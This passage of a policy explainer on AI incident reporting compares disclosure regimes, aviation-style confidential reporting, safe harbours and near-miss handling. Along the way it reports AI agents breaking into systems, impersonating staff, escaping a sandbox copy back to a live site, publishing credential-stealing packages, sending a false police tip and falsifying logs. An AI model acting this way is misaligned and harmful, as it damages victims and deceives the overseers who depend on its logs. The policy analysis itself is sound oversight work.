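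A high incident count does not show that a company's models are worse than a rival's. OpenAI has searched millions of records of its models' training and test runs for misbehaviour, using methods it improved after July. A company that searched only a few thousand would find fewer cases, even if its models misbehaved more often. To compare two companies, a reader would need to know how many runs each had examined, what its search could detect, and how many of the flagged cases staff had confirmed.

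A large review shows that companies hold a great deal of evidence that outsiders have not seen. It also suggests that many companies did not examine these records closely at the time. The public learned of OpenAI's October 2025 incident about 11 months after it happened.

### Cases that a legal duty brought to light

None of the six incidents in the table is known to have become public because a law required an AI developer to report it. Hugging Face revealed the attack on its systems and did not cite a legal duty in its statement. Researchers and journalists exposed the German wiki. Anthropic and Google announced their own cases, and OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack.

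The laws may still have had an effect. Reports to the AI Office and to California are confidential, so a law could work as intended without the public knowing. OpenAI reported both the Hugging Face attack and the German wiki to the AI Office, and the Code may have encouraged it to. The office then used its powers to ask for more than the companies had offered. The prospect of an inquiry may also have made voluntary disclosure more attractive, though there is no direct evidence of that.

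The list may also be a poor sample of what has happened, because it contains only incidents that a victim detected, a journalist uncovered or a company chose to announce. KQED pointed out in July that silence from Google, Meta and other developers did not mean they had nothing to report. The Chinese developers, Mistral AI and xAI had also announced no breakouts at that time. Within two months, Google and Meta had both disclosed breakouts.

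California's first annual summary of reported incidents, due from January 2027, should give some idea of how much the public has missed. If it lists no incidents, readers will not know whether none met the reporting threshold or developers failed to report them.

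## Choices in designing a reporting system

Several governments are writing or rewriting their reporting rules. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a California executive order directs a state agency to recommend changes to SB 53, including a definition of a critical safety incident that covers breakouts like the Hugging Face attack. Australia is preparing its first reporting law, and the White House has asked an official to design a federal process. Each government must decide who has to report, who receives the reports, and what happens to a company that admits a mistake.

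### Learning or accountability

Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe a reporting system by seven features, starting with its goal. The goal can be learning, which means collecting information that helps companies prevent future accidents, or accountability, which means identifying who was responsible and making them fix the problem or pay a penalty. Few systems do both, because the two goals call for different choices on most of the other features.

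| Feature | Suits learning | Suits accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies and their staff, to a body that cannot punish them | Companies and the public, to a regulator |
| How far the risk has developed | Flaws and near misses as well as harm | Severe harm |
| Legal force | Mostly voluntary | Mandatory, with penalties |
| Reporter's identity | Hidden from anyone who could retaliate | Known, at least to the regulator, if the reporter is a company |
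| What follows a report | Analysis and shared lessons | Audits, orders and fines |

The seventh feature is whether a system covers safety, security or violations of rights, and this depends less on the goal.

The EU's AI Office receives serious incident reports and can also fine the companies that send them, so companies have reason to involve lawyers in writing their reports. Wei and Heim suggest that governments that want both to gather incident information and to enforce rules may need separate systems. But separate systems can make the data harder to combine, as in American cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies run at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another.

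### Confidential reporting in aviation

A pilot who misunderstands an instruction and flies too close to another aircraft can report the mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation, but it asked NASA, which has no power over airlines or pilots, to run the system. NASA removes details that would identify the reporter, looks for hazards and warns the industry about them. The FAA generally cannot use a report to punish the person who sent it, but this protection does not cover accidents or criminal offences.

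The system has collected more than 2 million reports since 1975, some of which contained information that no other source had provided. Wei and Heim attribute its success to the protection it gives reporters and to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design.

Copying the design has not been enough to get most American railway companies to take part. NASA runs a similar system for them, but only 23 of about 800 had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

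AI developers may be no keener to take part than the railways. They compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share the technical details that others would need in order to learn from a failure. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which most AI companies lack. Pilots and air traffic controllers also have a settled vocabulary for what can go wrong, whereas American agencies did not define a near miss involving an AI agent until October 2026, in NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. Two companies could still rate the severity of the same event quite differently.

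In the United States, NIST could serve as an equivalent of NASA, since it does not regulate AI companies and the October practices include a channel for sharing near misses with it. Another drawback of reporting to regulators is that they may not try hard to collect reports, because a long list of incidents may make their own supervision look poor.

### Independent accident investigation

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board leads the investigation, rather than the airline or the FAA. The board has no regulatory powers, and the law protects it from political pressure. The airline and the manufacturer can supply experts, which gives them early access to the facts and a reason to cooperate. The board then publishes the probable cause and its recommendations, which the FAA may decline to follow.

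When METR investigated at OpenAI, the company chose the dates and subjects that the researchers could examine. CSET recommends that an independent agency investigate significant AI incidents. The Institute for Law & AI would instead let California's Office of Emergency Services compel records and testimony, examine a developer's systems with outside experts and publish what it finds. Giving these powers to an existing office would probably be quicker than creating an agency, but officials who had ignored a warning would then be investigating an accident that was partly their own fault.

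Crash investigators also depend on evidence that survives the crash. Airliners carry flight recorders, and operators must preserve the wreckage. After an AI incident, the evidence is mainly logs that the developer controls and that its agents may have tried to falsify, as OpenAI's agents did. The October practices call for tamper-resistant logs, as Hoefer notes, but the practices are voluntary. NIST's November 2026 workshop bulletin still lists evidence collection as an area for future work.

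Investigators of AI incidents have the advantage of being able to restart a model from the moment before it misbehaved and watch what it does, as the British institute did with Mythos 5. This is possible only if the developer has kept that version of the model and its instructions.

### Mandatory or voluntary

Voluntary disclosure often comes late. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached the Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had entered three companies' systems, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta. Companies that volunteer information also attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent, as Arnold and Llerena point out.

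A legal duty to report can change how companies behave as well as what officials know. In 2023 research that Wei and Heim summarise, Kesari found that mandatory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. The wording of the duty also matters. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. When states closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

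The industry accepts some mandatory reporting but wants it kept narrow. In a May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum shares the European Commission's worry about excessive reports and argues that near misses should be reported through voluntary channels. Its members would have to file the mandatory reports, so they have an interest in keeping the list of reportable incidents short.

Voluntary reporting can reveal events that no law covers. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a test that Trajectory Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, ran in October 2026. The company gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for answers that did not exist, tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the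 site, but they worked out that it was a copy and returned to the real one twice. Both organisations published accounts, though no regulator required them to. Each also knew that the other might publish first. That pressure is absent when the victim does not know whose agent was responsible.

CSET proposes combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports of events outside the mandatory rules, and a simple channel for reports from the public. This seems the most sensible arrangement because the three groups see different things.

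### Confidential or public

Publishing a company's account of an incident lets people outside government find mistakes in it. Arnold and Llerena observe that academics, sceptics and employees of rival developers raised many of the best questions about the Hugging Face attack within days. Officials who received the same account in confidence would have had to think of those questions themselves. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the final version of the White House's private framework included no process for public incident reporting.

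Publishing a full report immediately could expose a security flaw that hasn't been fixed, and it gives critics and competitors material to use against the company. A developer could send the full report to officials first and publish a shorter one once the flaw was fixed.

The people whom an incident affects should not have to wait for either version of the report. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Hoefer reports that the company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay. A deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would have applied to only the last few days of that delay.

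### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, argues that existing rules do not reliably get incidents reported, investigated or learned from, and recommends considerable changes to them.

| Recommendation | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | The EU Code does not require separate reports, and California covers only some deception by models |
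| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | California does, while lawyers dispute how far the EU does |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Neither the EU nor California does |
| Make it easier to attribute agents' actions | Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it, but not which model |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | The EU Code sets a minimum of five years for incident records, but lets a developer alter the model |
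| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | Under the EU Code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a fine remains possible |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | The EU asks for corrective measures but does not make developers share lessons with one another |

The recommendations on preserving data and attributing agents are mostly technical. The recommendations on near misses and safe harbours are harder to get right, because each could defeat its own purpose.

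### Near misses by the thousand

Near misses are much more common than accidents, by as much as 300 to one according to an estimate that Wei and Heim cite. Reports of near misses may be especially useful for overseeing AI agents, because an agent's failure often has no simple technical fix. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that "there's no patch to issue" when a model uses access it should not have had.

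The aviation system has handled an average of more than 40,000 reports a year, so volume is not an obstacle in itself. But a pilot or mechanic decided that each of those reports was worth writing, whereas an automated monitor also flags many harmless episodes. American agencies define a near miss as an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of an incident, and a cautious lawyer could apply that definition to thousands of episodes.

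Suppose a developer's monitor flags 30,000 episodes in three months. Staff find that 29,400 were harmless, 570 were repeated attempts to exploit eight known weaknesses, and 30 involved an agent getting past a safeguard without doing any damage. The developer could send officials 38 entries instead of 30,000, with one for each of the 30 safeguard failures and one for each of the eight weaknesses. Each entry on a weakness would include the number of attempts and an example. The developer would also state how many runs it had searched.

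They would still rely on the company's sorting, but they could check it by reviewing a small random sample of the episodes the company called harmless. If the company had wrongly dismissed 1% of those 29,400 episodes, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one mistake.

The Institute for Law & AI proposes two triggers for reporting. Developers would always report certain observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, even if no one was harmed. They would also report near misses and other incidents that they considered important to public safety. The list of events is the better safeguard, because a company can always say it did not consider a near miss important. Either trigger could tempt developers to monitor less, so the institute would also require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

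### Safe harbours and negligence

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal consequences if it reports an incident. In other industries, fear of liability is a common reason for not reporting. In a survey of healthcare workers cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for use in court.

The EU's AI Office investigated OpenAI after the company reported the Hugging Face attack, which gives other developers a reason to be cautious about reporting. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this incident, and Bastians and Herbosch think uncertainty about the law may partly explain why.

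However, a broad safe harbour could protect a company that failed to prevent the incident it reports. Suppose a developer ignores two alerts that its test agents have reached the internet. A week later, the agents break into a clinic's network, and the developer reports the break-in the next morning. A rule that cancelled every penalty would reward the prompt report, but it would also excuse the week of inaction that made the break-in possible.

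A narrower rule could stop the regulator from using the report itself as evidence but let it use the logs. The regulator could then still fine the developer for ignoring the alerts, but the developer would have a reason to leave them out of its report. To address that, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests combining protection for taking part in a reporting scheme with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. A developer that concealed the alerts would then risk a second penalty.

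Bastians and Herbosch propose a milder version for the EU. The AI Office could announce that it will treat providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and will focus on monitoring them rather than sanctioning them. It could do this without new legislation, but it could not easily tell whether a provider had reported everything.

Protection is easiest to justify for near misses, since nobody has been hurt or needs compensation. Aviation excludes accidents from protection for the same reason. A similar rule for AI would encourage companies to report the events they can most easily hide, without protecting a developer whose negligence had injured someone.

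### Passing lessons to other developers

The most developed channel between companies is the Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 agreement to share information about flaws, threats and capabilities. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security. The forum reports that the sharing has led to concrete improvements, but its brief does not describe them. The categories predate the breakouts of 2026. An agent's escape through a badly configured server might fit under flaws or capabilities, but the brief does not require members to share such a case.

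In August 2026, a group of more than 120 technology organisations convened by the chipmaker Nvidia proposed a wider scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reports that members would share incidents and near misses confidentially, notify affected organisations promptly, and turn the findings into reusable tests and guidance. No single company would control the findings. The draft covers open and proprietary systems, but it has the same problem as the railway scheme, which is that nobody has to join.

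Some lessons also need to be shared sooner than others. If agents escape through a flaw in a service that several developers use, the other developers need to know within hours. A finding about how training encourages agents to ignore limits may take months to confirm and remain useful for years. The Institute for Law & AI proposes letting California send confidential alerts to developers exposed to the same flaw, which would suit the urgent cases.

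The forum warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. That is a good reason not to treat a message to a competitor as a formal report, but it doesn't justify exempting the incident itself from reporting, since a company could then warn its rivals without telling the government.

### Open models and agents run by others

Most of these proposals assume that a large developer can see what its model does. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, usually cannot, because people run copies on their own computers. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a summary of their memo for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that this is a serious gap in New York's RAISE Act. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power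 a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another, and that the worm could change its strategy as it spread.

Thresholds based on training compute are a poor way to judge the risk from AI agents. A modest model with access to a company's email and bank account may do more damage than a frontier model that can only answer questions. Matias and Zhang propose judging risk by how independently an agent acts, where people use it and what tools it has. They also propose extending reporting along the supply chain, from model developers to the companies that build and run agents.

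Suppose a small software company builds a bookkeeping agent on a downloaded model, and the agent sends 200 false invoices from an accountant's office. The model's developer has no record of this, the software company may have only a complaint, and the accountant has the invoices. Under a supply-chain rule, the accountant could report to the software company, which would have to pass on serious cases. People already tend to complain to whoever is closest to them in the supply chain. In a European Commission poll about faulty products, 81% of those who had reported a problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency.

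Requiring every business that runs an agent to report incidents would be expensive to enforce, since developers have already released hundreds of thousands of agent tools. Matias and Zhang recommend making reports easier to file. One model is the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of many kinds of emergency and passes each to the right agency. Criminals who release a worm will not report it however easy filing is, so officials will depend on victims and security firms to report deliberate misuse.

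Outsiders may also be the first to notice harm that arises when several companies' agents interact. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, cite Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and pushed prices up without explicit agreement. They criticise the EU's draft guidance on high-risk systems for giving users, researchers and civil society no structured way to report such cases.

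### What public databases can count

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, and its editors decide which submissions to publish. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, launched in 2023, instead searches the web for news reports of incidents and classifies them automatically.

Both depend heavily on media reports. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) thinks the cases they collect are probably a small fraction of the total. The media may publish dozens of articles about a chatbot that insults a celebrity but miss an agent that quietly corrupts a small firm's accounts. News reports also rarely include the logs or instructions an engineer would need to find the cause of an incident.

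The OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025 to make incident records from different sources easier to combine. It lists 29 criteria for describing an incident, including the harm and its severity, and is separate from the OECD's Hiroshima questionnaire. Governments can adapt the framework to their own laws, but its use is voluntary, and Wei and Heim expect industry adoption to be difficult.

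Even with identical forms, the number of recorded incidents can rise while the rate of incidents falls. Suppose a database records 200 incidents in a year when people give AI agents 1 billion tasks, and 300 the next year, when they give them 3 billion. The count has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 200 incidents per billion tasks to 100. The count might also rise only because more journalists had started covering AI.

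By comparing several reporting systems, a researcher estimated that the FAA received reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. To make a similar estimate for AI incidents, officials would need overlapping sources that describe incidents in the same way, and developers would have to disclose how much people use their models.
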